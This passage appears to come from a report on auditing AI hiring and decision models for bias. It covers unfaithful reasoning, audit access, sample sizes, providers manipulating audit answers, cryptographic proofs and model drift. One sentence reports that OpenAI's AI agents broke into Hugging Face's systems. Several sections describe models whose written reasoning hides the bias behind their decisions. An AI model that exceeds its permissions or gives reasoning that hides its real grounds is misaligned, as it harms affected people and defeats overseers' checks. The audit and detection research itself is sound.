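Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator can read it without access to the weights. To look for bias, Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for references to race or sex in the tests where models showed clear gaps. They used keyword searches and a second language model as a reader, and found no references to either. They then turned to Claude 4 Sonnet and closely examined its reasoning on 63 CVs for which it had changed its decision when the name changed. Again they found none.

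One of those CVs described a long military career in IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the same CV and listed the military background and dated presentation among its reasons. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used an automated search of seven models and found the same problem. Their software changed one detail of an application at a time, then checked whether the model's reasoning cited that detail when the decision changed. In hiring, they found unmentioned biases of about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly favouring women or candidates with Black-sounding names. In a lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more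 often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

A mention of race doesn't prove that race affected the decision, either. In one comparison, race-related details appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. In lending decisions, Grok's responses sometimes mentioned such details only to dismiss them as irrelevant. An investigator who counted mentions would have suspected Grok most, though its responses may simply have been more open.

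*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely biased reasoning was linked to biased answers in five small models, across 11 kinds of bias. The test questions tempted the models to rely on a stereotype, for example by asking who committed a crime when the text didn't say. The correlation was below 0.6 in every case, where 1 is a perfect match. The true relationship may be stronger, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as biased and used another language model to judge the reasoning.

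The reasoning did have some influence on the answers, because the models generally answered more fairly when Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompts. Written reasoning can therefore suggest what to test next, but the hospital could not defend itself by showing that the technician's assessment never mentioned sex.

### What internal tests add to output tests

Paired tests and comparisons of real outcomes remain the better evidence of how a model treats people, because they measure its decisions. An internal test can help explain a gap they find. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and behave acceptably. The later training shifted the model's internal calculations in favour of hiring marginalised racial and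 gender groups, but slightly against disabled people. In the safety part of that training data, material on how a group is perceived or treated covered disability 33% less often than race. This gives the developer something specific to try changing, though it doesn't prove that the missing material caused the difference.

Internal tests may also matter when a company uses a model's activations directly, for example to rank images or screen candidates. The image models that associated nurses with women but answered "male" could pass a test of their answers, while a search tool built on their activations could still reflect the association.

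Researchers would also like to predict bias before a model is used in realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks found hints that models with more prominent race or gender features in simple tests later showed larger gaps. But they had too few models to be confident, and they could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

A direction found in one task may not work in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found a representation of race in university admissions decisions and applied it to hiring. This reduced their measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model, but the method transferred poorly to other settings and hardly worked in Llama 3.2. Karvonen and Marks had more success with larger models and a different way of finding the direction, so the failure may not be general.

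Removing a characteristic can also be the wrong remedy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Training for acceptable behaviour raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64% to 91%, where an even split would be 50%. The trained models tended to represent the two words as colours, which may have kept their safeguards against racism from taking effect. When the researchers inserted activations from a text plainly about race, the share in a smaller model fell from 97% to 71%. Some of these pairings may have little to do with people if the model treats the words as colours, and the experiment didn't involve decisions about applicants. Still, an investigator who edits a model should rerun the paired test afterwards, because weakening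 the model's representation of race could widen the gap.

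## How much access, data, computing and skill an audit needs

An investigator can compare selection rates with only a table of totals, but she needs white-box access and a powerful computer to edit a model's activations. She may lose months in negotiations if she asks for more than her test requires, or miss the bias she is looking for if she accepts too little.

### The dispute over black-box access

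Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so the investigator tests the cases she thinks of and may miss a failure that only unusual cases trigger. She can't examine the parts of a system separately, for example to tell whether a fair answer came from the model or from a filter that blocked an unfair one. A developer who knows what her test looks like can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. If she does find bias, she learns little about how to correct it.

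They also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the investigator submits thousands of paired applications to the hospital's language model and finds no gap between women and men. Other applications might still reveal one. If no probe could detect an applicant's sex in the model's activations, she would have a stronger reason to think that sex makes no difference. This result is probably rare, because the activations of a model that reads names will usually contain some trace of the applicant's sex.

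*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. Each of the first three is compatible with many different trained models, so only the trained model shows how the system behaves. The paper concludes that auditors should get at least black-box access to it. This access exposes few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model. New York City's hiring audit law requires selection rates and impact ratios, and the paper finds no clear need for more than black-box access to calculate them, provided the auditor has a realistic set of applicants.

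The two positions are closer than they look, because *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* describes what a rigorous audit requires, while the other paper sets a minimum and acknowledges that it won't always be enough. Black-box tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The other paper also agrees with Casper and colleagues that access to a model's internals can be more useful for working out how to fix the model.

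The papers disagree about routine audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* considers full access often unnecessary, because nobody can design a new audit around the details of every system. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence in biased models. The papers also differ on how far to trust a model's answers. A recruiter who knows about a test can hide a prejudice, but the results of a black-box test of an AI system are, according to the first paper, "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That is true only if the developer connects the auditor to the real model and does not alter its answers, and the paper lists manipulation as a problem for future work.

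The difference comes partly from what each side wants to find. Many of the failures that worry Casper and colleagues are rare, and a single one may be serious. An impact ratio, by contrast, compares averages, which an investigator can estimate well from a random sample of outputs. Neither paper measured how much extra access improves an audit.

### What extra access achieved in an experiment

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access, data and computing an audit needs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small neural networks on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked a person's group. They rewarded some networks for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, so the networks had a wide range of fairness gaps, measured as the difference between the average predictions for the two groups.

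The researchers then trained a probe to estimate a network's gap from its responses to a set of queries, and tested the probe on 253 networks it had not seen. They repeated this with different numbers of queries, sizes of probe and levels of access:

| What they increased | From | To | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per estimate | 4 | 100 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Size of the probe | 500 parameters | 200,000 parameters | 0.02–0.10 |
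| Access | Final prediction only | Raw score and all hidden layers | 0.01–0.03 |

An error of 0.10 means the estimate was off by 10 percentage points. The figures for queries come from probes with at least 10,000 parameters, since smaller ones could not make full use of the extra data. Internal access added little because the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate the gap, which is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

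Access mattered much more when the developer might be lying. In a second experiment, with 1,500 other small networks, a simulated developer answered some queries with the network's response to a different person, chosen to reverse the decision without looking suspicious. A probe that saw only the final decisions could not tell these answers from honest ones, however many queries it had. It scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, seeing the network's raw score raised the probe's result by 0.08, seeing the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, so many dishonest answers went undetected, at least by probes with little data.

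A third experiment, on false answers from four large language models, suggests that such results don't transfer easily. With full access and plenty of data, probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained to detect but 0.67 on other kinds.

Goyal and colleagues present these as illustrations, and an investigator should be careful about applying the fairness result to a real hiring model. The networks took five numbers as input, while a language model takes whole CVs. The researchers could train their probe on 1,155 networks whose gaps they knew, but the investigator has one model and doesn't know its gap, so she would compare the two averages. The experiment measured computing by the size of the probe, and even the largest probe would run on a laptop, so the results don't show how much computing it takes to analyse a large model. The experiment also measured only the size of a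 gap. An investigator who wants to know what caused it may still need to look inside the model.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

If queries are expensive or the developer limits them, the investigator may want to stop as soon as she has an answer. A sequential test has stopping rules designed for this kind of repeated checking. If she instead ran an ordinary z-test after every query and stopped the first time z passed 1.96, she would report bias in a fair model far more than 5% of the time, because random variation could push z past 1.96 at any of the checks.

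*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that tests whether a model's rates of positive decisions for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. After each query, the software compares the best explanation of the data that involves a gap above five points with the best one that involves a smaller gap or none. It reports a violation when the data are at least 16 times as likely under the first, and compliance when they are nearly five times as likely under the second. Otherwise it continues, up to 4,000 queries.

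They tried this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with three kinds of output. A logit is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability. These are the average numbers of queries before the test stopped, for one model trained on each of two datasets:

| Dataset | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
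| Adult, a standard research dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Richer outputs help because a yes-or-no decision discards information. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99 both become "yes", but their logits are about 0.4 and 4.6. The size of the gap mattered even more than the type of output, because a gap far above the limit takes much less data to establish.

Tests on probabilities and logits need fewer queries, but they compare average scores rather than decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a probability of 0.9 and every woman 0.6, and accepts everyone above 0.5. The model accepts everybody despite the large gap in scores. An investigator who used only 708 queries would therefore have good evidence of a gap in scores, but would still need to check whether the decisions differ.

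Logits did not consistently help with a second measure, equal opportunity, which compares only people who actually earned more than $50,000. The California model met the five-point limit on this measure. The test using decisions usually reached that conclusion, after 2,711 queries on average, while the test using logits was usually inconclusive.

Stopping early also made the audits less reliable. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues used all 4,000 queries to compare the California model's decisions, they detected the 9.2-point gap in all 20 runs. The sequential test detected it in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. The test's stopping rules don't guarantee a particular error rate. The test worked best on the 17.2-point gap, which it detected every time using decisions alone.

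An investigator may also save queries by choosing each one based on the answers so far. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that picks informative comparisons between groups from a pool of realistic cases. In the paper's experiments, the method estimated the gap between groups accurately while the answers were still compatible with several different models. This result could help an investigator negotiate with a vendor that fears she will copy its model.

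### How many people a comparison needs

Before asking for data, the investigator should work out how many people she needs. She chooses the smallest gap she wants to be able to detect and the chance of detecting it, called the power of the test. With 5% significance and 80% power, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

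Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

If the hospital's model selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group. If it selects 5% of men and 4% of women, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 per group. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the lower selection rates require more than 17 times as many people. A hospital with a few hundred applicants a year would take decades to supply that many.

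Small groups cause the same difficulty, and a larger comparison group helps only up to a point. At selection rates of 50% and 40%, the investigator would need about 190 women even with data on an unlimited number of men. Several years of records may not include 190 women over 50 who have taken a career break. Measuring error rates takes even more data, because a false positive rate uses only the people whom the model should not have flagged.

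Paired tests need fewer cases than comparisons of unrelated people. In the earlier example, the language model invited only the man in 10% of pairs and only the woman in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point gap, the investigator would need roughly 470 applications, each submitted under both names. If she compared unrelated men and women instead, at the example's selection rates of 55% and 50%, she would need about 1,560 people in each group. She can also write more test applications if she needs them, which she can't do with real applicants.

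### What incomplete and synthetic data hide

Having enough records doesn't help if they lack information the audit needs. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested this at the University of Oxford by simulating audits of two models for racial bias. One model predicted whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other who in New York had public health insurance. The study audited each model with complete data, then with data reduced in various ways, and compared the results.

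Audits became unreliable with fewer than about 1,000 records. In one case, where the true gap was seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 suggested bias against the wrong group. These figures probably overstate the risk of error for an auditor with a simple random sample, because the researchers also retrained the model and resampled the data each time.

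Missing inputs were harder to deal with. If an organisation removes columns to protect privacy and the auditor then runs the model on what remains, the model no longer scores people as it normally would. The parole results became unreliable after the researchers removed five to seven of the least important inputs, and the insurance results after only two or three. When the bias was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't have the full list of inputs may not realise that some are missing, so she should ask for the records along with the model's original scores, which aren't affected by removing columns later.

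Synthetic data performed worst. The researchers tried four programs that generate artificial records, and whenever the real data showed a disparity, the synthetic data understated it. With records from one program, PrivBayes, the model appeared to treat groups equally every time, however biased it was. Another program used a Gaussian copula, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. If a developer offers synthetic data instead of real records, its model may therefore be more likely to pass the audit.

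Both models in the study treated the racial groups fairly similarly, so the researchers created cases of large bias by reassigning people's race according to the model's predictions. Real disparities have more complicated causes, and incomplete data might hide them more or less than it hid these artificial ones.

The plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) advises readers to take a disparity seriously even when the data are imperfect, because incomplete data usually hide bias. This is a reasonable general rule, but the study includes an exception. When the model treated both groups alike and only the disadvantaged group's records had missing values, the audit found a disparity that did not exist. Investigators should compare the rate of missing values in each group before they trust a finding that a disparity does or does not exist.

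#### When totals are enough

An organisation can protect individuals by adding a small random number to each of the four totals for each group, a technique called differential privacy. Zaccour and colleagues could change each total by about two people on average and still get reliable results with 1,000 people, or by about 20 with more than 5,000.

Group totals alone have been enough for one official finding. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the Dutch tax authority's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud. It had only the counts for each group and could not run the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But totals don't explain why a gap between groups exists, and investigators can't use them to examine a combination of traits that the organisation didn't count.

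An auditor who has records but neither the model's scores nor access to the model can try to build a copy of it. She needs to know what type of model it is and how the developer configured it. She also needs more data, because she has to train the copy on some records and test it on the others. In the parole example, she would have needed about 2.6 times as many records for a similarly reliable result.

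### Proving that a fairer model was possible

Computing becomes a serious obstacle when a rejected applicant sues in the United States and has to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Taken literally, this requirement could mean that the applicant has to train a rival to a large commercial model without the developer's data, staff or computers.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to show that such an alternative exists. The claimant's expert trains as few as seven small models, with different degrees of pressure to treat the groups equally. The expert measures each model's prediction error and fairness gap, then estimates a curve showing the lowest error achievable at each size of gap. A formula then predicts where the curve would lie for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model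 is well above the curve, a developer could have reduced its gap without making it less accurate.

The expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and of the full training set. The defendant has to supply most of this but doesn't have to reveal the model. But Cen and colleagues tested the formula only in small experiments on synthetic data. A court might also want to see an actual alternative, or doubt that the employer could have found one at reasonable cost.

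For most other audits, computing is a minor expense. An ordinary laptop can run the hospital's formula or a model like Rotterdam's as often as the investigator likes, and testing 470 pairs of applications takes only 940 requests to a language model. White-box work on a language model costs more. Mistral Small, one of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited, has 24 billion weights, which take up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for most laptops, but it fits on a single data-centre processor, which an investigator can rent by the hour. White-box work on a leading commercial model would normally have to run on the developer's machines.

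### Money, staff and skills

Published prices for bias audits are scarce. The nearest figures come from Brundage and colleagues, who estimated the cost of safety and security audits at leading AI companies. They put the lowest of their four levels of scrutiny at $300,000 to $600,000 for work lasting several weeks to a few months. The next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. They describe these estimates as very uncertain. An audit of one hiring model covers far less ground and should cost much less, but nobody can work out its price from these figures.

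Even important investigations may have very few staff. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. This was a security investigation, but a small team auditing for bias would face the same limits on what it could check in a week.

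Regulators may be short of staff too. Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may have the legal power to audit algorithms but lack the resources, and usually investigate in other ways. Being able to demand a model's weights is of little use if nobody at the authority can analyse them. Funding is also a problem for auditors outside government. Casper and colleagues observe that looking for faults in AI systems may not be profitable, and that existing external audits of advanced models relied largely on private money.

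The developer's engineers can save an auditor a lot of time. After the research organisation METR evaluated one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more if it had known more about METR's methods. But an auditor who reveals her tests in advance gives the developer a chance to prepare for them. She can ask for help with running the model while keeping the test cases to herself.

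Few people have all the skills a full audit requires. A statistician would know not to pool results from different jobs, and a machine learning specialist would check whether an edit had damaged the model. A lawyer can say which groups and comparisons matter legally. Someone who has run a laboratory would know whether repeated tests are a fair measure of a technician's work. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists uncertainty about which fairness measure to use as a common obstacle for auditors, and statistics alone can't resolve it.

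Interviewing is easy to overlook because it produces no numbers. It gave the journalists in Rotterdam profiles to test, and in Amsterdam it might have alerted the city to how reweighting affected parents. Interviews with staff can also reveal who chose the label and whether recruiters follow the score.

Nobody seems to have measured how long each kind of test takes, so the times below are rough estimates. They don't include the time needed to get access and data.

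| Audit question | Access | Data | Computing | Time | Main skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model select one group less often? | Totals for each group | Hundreds of people per group, or thousands if it selects few | Spreadsheet | Days | Statistics, discrimination law |
| Does it make more mistakes about one group? | Totals or individual records, with true outcomes | Hundreds or thousands of people per group who count towards the error rate | Laptop | Days to weeks | Statistics, domain knowledge |
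| Does changing one characteristic change the result? | Black-box | Hundreds of realistic cases | Laptop, plus API fees for a language model | Days to weeks | Statistics, domain knowledge |
| Would this applicant have had a different result? | Black-box, with the same model version and instructions | Her full application | Laptop | Days | Discrimination law, statistics, interviewing |
| Did the label or the choice of records introduce bias? | Outside-the-box | Training records, their sources and a second measure of the outcome | Laptop for tables, large servers for web text | Weeks to months | Domain knowledge, interviewing, statistics |
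| What inside the model causes a gap? | White-box | Cases that show the gap, and others to check for side effects | Laptop for a formula, data-centre processors for a language model | Days for a formula, weeks to months for a language model | Machine learning, statistics |
| Could the developer have built a fairer model that was just as accurate? | Outside-the-box, including the model's size | Test data and a sample of the training data | Enough to train several small models | Weeks to months | Machine learning, statistics, discrimination law |

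## Whether the audited model is the one people face

Every test of a running model measures whichever model the company connects to the investigator's queries, and the hospital's applicants may face something different. The company could give auditors special answers, or the model may change after the audit. Staff or other software may also decide which applications reach the model and how its scores are used.

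### Answers meant only for the auditor

A company that recognises an auditor's queries could answer them differently from everyone else's. Recognising them may be easy, because regulators usually announce an audit in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from advertising in which, Reuters reported in 2025, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then removed the adverts those searches would find.

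A few false answers can distort an audit's result. If an auditor submits applications from 200 women and 200 men, changing two answers can shift the gap in selection rates by one percentage point.

### Checking answers against other evidence

An investigator who has her own cases with known outcomes can use them to look for signs that a company is manipulating its answers. In the method studied in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), she counts how often the company's answers differ from the known outcomes, and suspects manipulation if they differ more often than a good, honest model's would.

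The auditor has to keep these cases secret. The researchers proved that a company that knows what she will compare its answers with can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. The method also assumes that the company's real model is reasonably accurate. If the outcomes in the auditor's data show no gap between groups, she cannot detect a company that falsifies its answers to look fair.

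The researchers simulated audits with US census records and celebrity photographs, and found that a company could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the model had to recognise whether someone was smiling, the company could no longer hide a gap once the auditor made enough queries. In the other three tests, including both that predicted employment, it could still hide some gap from an auditor with 5,000 queries. Unmanipulated models recognise smiles about equally well, so false answers stand out. Hiring is probably closer to the harder tasks, because unmanipulated models can make different predictions about who will be a good technician.

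Answers that the same model gave to ordinary users are better evidence than true outcomes. The investigator could collect decisions from real applicants, or query a public version of the model through an ordinary account, and then include the same cases in the official audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of these checks exposes a false answer:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

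Here the company falsifies m of its n answers, the auditor has k checks, and q is the chance that the company can't tell a check from the other questions. With 20 false answers out of 400, 20 checks and a q of 0.8, the chance of detection is about 56%. With only two false answers and the other values unchanged, the chance is about 8%.

The formula assumes that the same model always gives the same answer to the same case. Language models don't, so a single mismatch proves little and the investigator has to repeat each query. Collecting the cases takes the most work. For a hiring model with no public version, she would have to find applicants willing to share their applications and results.

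### Hiding the audit questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep the company from learning which answers the auditor checks. The two first agree on a large set of cases. The company records its model's answer to each one and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a random sample and learns only those answers, using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up database entries without revealing which ones.

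Under the new procedure, the company can no longer falsify only the audited cases. In a simulation with the COMPAS data, a simulated company tried to hide half of a 16-point racial gap from an auditor who examined 1,389 of 2,778 cases. It needed 39 false answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new procedure. With 50 checks, the chance of detection was 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% under the new procedure.

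That improvement may be overstated. The 156 false answers would remove the entire gap, and the researchers' formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. A company willing to risk failing the audit could falsify fewer answers and be harder to catch. In another simulation, where the gap was under one point and the smallest group made up 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed below 3%.

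The procedure takes the auditor little time, since looking up an answer in a 128-mebibyte database took about 28 milliseconds. The company has to run its model on more cases than the auditor will use, and a regulator may have to compel it to take part. The result also depends on how closely the agreed cases resemble real applicants. Because the company knows the whole set of cases, it can still falsify answers to all of them.

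Audit questions are also harder to recognise when they come from many organisations. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that organisations such as hospitals, employers and civil society groups query a language model with their own records and share only the totals. They assume that the company can't tell these queries from ordinary traffic.

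The new risk in this arrangement is that an auditor might secretly work for the company and invent her totals. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made a model with a 23-point gap look fair. The researchers' defence gives less weight to an auditor whose new totals don't fit her earlier ones. It kept models with moderate or large gaps from ever passing as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. It worked less well for nearly fair models, and it assumes that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate.

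### Committing to a fixed model

A company could answer all of an auditor's questions honestly and still replace the model the next day. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated in *Fairness Auditing* how far the company could widen a gap if the new model had to match the old one only on the audited cases.

Suppose the old model accepts 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women. A new model could widen the gap by accepting the 200 rejected men and rejecting the 250 accepted women. If the auditor has recorded the old model's answers for 150 of these 450 people, the company can still change the answers for the other 300. The gap could then grow from 10 percentage points to 70. Few employers would want such a distorted model, and the gap grew less in the researchers' experiments with real types of model. Larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but didn't eliminate it.

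To rule out such a swap, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. If the company changes any weight, the code no longer matches. Calculating the code takes little computation and publishing it doesn't reveal the weights, but someone still has to verify that the committed model is the one answering applicants. The code also covers only the material used to calculate it, so a commitment to the weights wouldn't reveal that the hospital had changed its instructions to the model or raised the threshold for an interview.

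### Cryptographic proofs

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that cryptographically proves that a committed language model produced a given answer from a given prompt. The auditor can check the proof without the weights, and the guarantee rests only on cryptographic assumptions.

For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, more than 40 times as long as running the model on the same text, and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs for a paired test with 470 applications, each submitted under two names, would cost about $60 and take 24 hours if every request were 4,096 tokens long.

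The system works only on a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, so the company would have to use the whole-number version for applicants too. Otherwise, the auditor would be testing a slightly different model from the one applicants face. The proofs also reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model.

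FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights secret. It has handled a model with about 400 billion parameters, but Anthropic measured it on passages of 1,024 tokens, and a long CV with the hospital's instructions might be longer than that. By default, each proof checks only one token of the answer, which is enough for a "yes" or "no".

Faster methods check less of a model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to all of a model's intermediate calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. A full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters took 388 seconds with an older system. The faster method could miss a false calculation outside the revealed path, and it reveals some of the model's weights.

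Other researchers have tried to prove fairness itself. *FairZK* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It took 343 seconds to prove a fairness measure for a secret model with 47 million parameters. Mistral Small, one of the language models described earlier, is about 500 times larger. FairZK calculates its measure from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, so the result may not match the selection rates of real applicants.

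A proof about the auditor's queries doesn't show which model answered the applicants. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) instead proves fairness on the queries a model receives in normal use. Users send the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each query, so the company can't alter its records before the audit. For the hospital, the vendor would have to cooperate, and the applicants' software would have to send the commitments.

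### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area whose contents the computer's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an auditor can use one to check that the agreed model is loaded. The processor measures the code and data in the protected area, then signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor compares the report with the measurements she expects for that model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) runs the whole test in such an area, which hides the auditor's data from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor.

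The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and have an up-to-date list of the expected measurements. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the stated guarantee for Nvidia's H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if the company under audit owns the machine. Secure hardware avoids the heavy calculations of a full cryptographic proof, but the company has to run the model on suitable chips for applicants as well as auditors.

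### When the model changes after the audit

A hospital that rents a language model may be using a different model next year, even if no one has acted dishonestly. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests to models from five providers. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each comparison, the business proposal stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

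Of the four models in the first audit, in September 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. The prompts were identical, and each test used 5,400 requests. The table shows four of the nine effects that Facchini measured. Each figure is the difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation, and a positive number favours the founder named first:

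| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite or non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman or man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or American university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Taken together, the nine effects changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005). No single change remained significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for any one change in the table. The results from September and October 2026 did not differ detectably.

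Facchini could not determine the cause. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or replaced it with another under the same name, and the 2025 records don't include which version answered. Facchini also repeated each 2026 test only once, too few times to measure how much results normally vary.

On the original proposal, every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, and so did the models that replaced the retired ones. An old audit may therefore still show which group a model favours, but the impact ratio can cross the 0.8 threshold even if that group stays the same.

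Bias can also move to a different part of the decision. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,400 more on average than other founders. Its successor reduced that difference to €9,400, but the gap in how often it funded the two groups grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

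#### Version records and new audits

Providers decide when these changes happen. Facchini read six companies' policies on retiring models. The longest notice any of them promised was six months, and one company made no promise. OpenAI promises six months for models like GPT-4.1, with exceptions for safety and compliance, but gave three. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Since October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it disclosed in a list of changes on its website.

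Facchini recommends that users choose a dated version where the provider offers one, and record which version answers each request. In the technician's case, this record would show whether the investigator tested the version that rejected her. The hospital should also record its instructions and settings, because a change in either could alter the result.

Facchini thinks a retirement notice, a redirected name or a new version number should trigger another audit. The hospital could add its own triggers, such as new instructions or a new threshold. But these triggers miss unannounced changes. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while its version label stayed the same. Facchini can't say whether this was a real change or normal variation.

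Repeating a small, fixed set of paired tests every month would help detect unannounced changes. The investigator should run the set several times at the start to measure how much the results vary between runs. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids much of this problem because it decides when the model changes.

### The process around the model

Even when a model is stable and its answers are honest, auditing it alone leaves out the people who use it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed candidates through Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. Analysts there turn an employer's vacancy into search terms and filters, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The employer makes the final decision.

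Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, the auditing firm whose method the study uses. The study recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators, which is the kind of work Eticas does. This is a reason to judge the recommendation separately from the data, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The data contain about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting rates for different kinds of job were less even:

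| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap between women and men was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but were absent from the data. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

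As with pymetrics, an overall figure hid disparities in particular jobs. But the Barcelona figures also measure different outcomes, since the overall figure covers hiring and the figures for each type of job cover shortlisting. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the model's outputs alone would have passed the system. An audit of overall shortlisting rates might have failed it. In 2017, when roughly 18% of candidates were shortlisted, the rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points, which implies a ratio of about 0.7 between them. By 2022 the gap had narrowed to 1.3 points.

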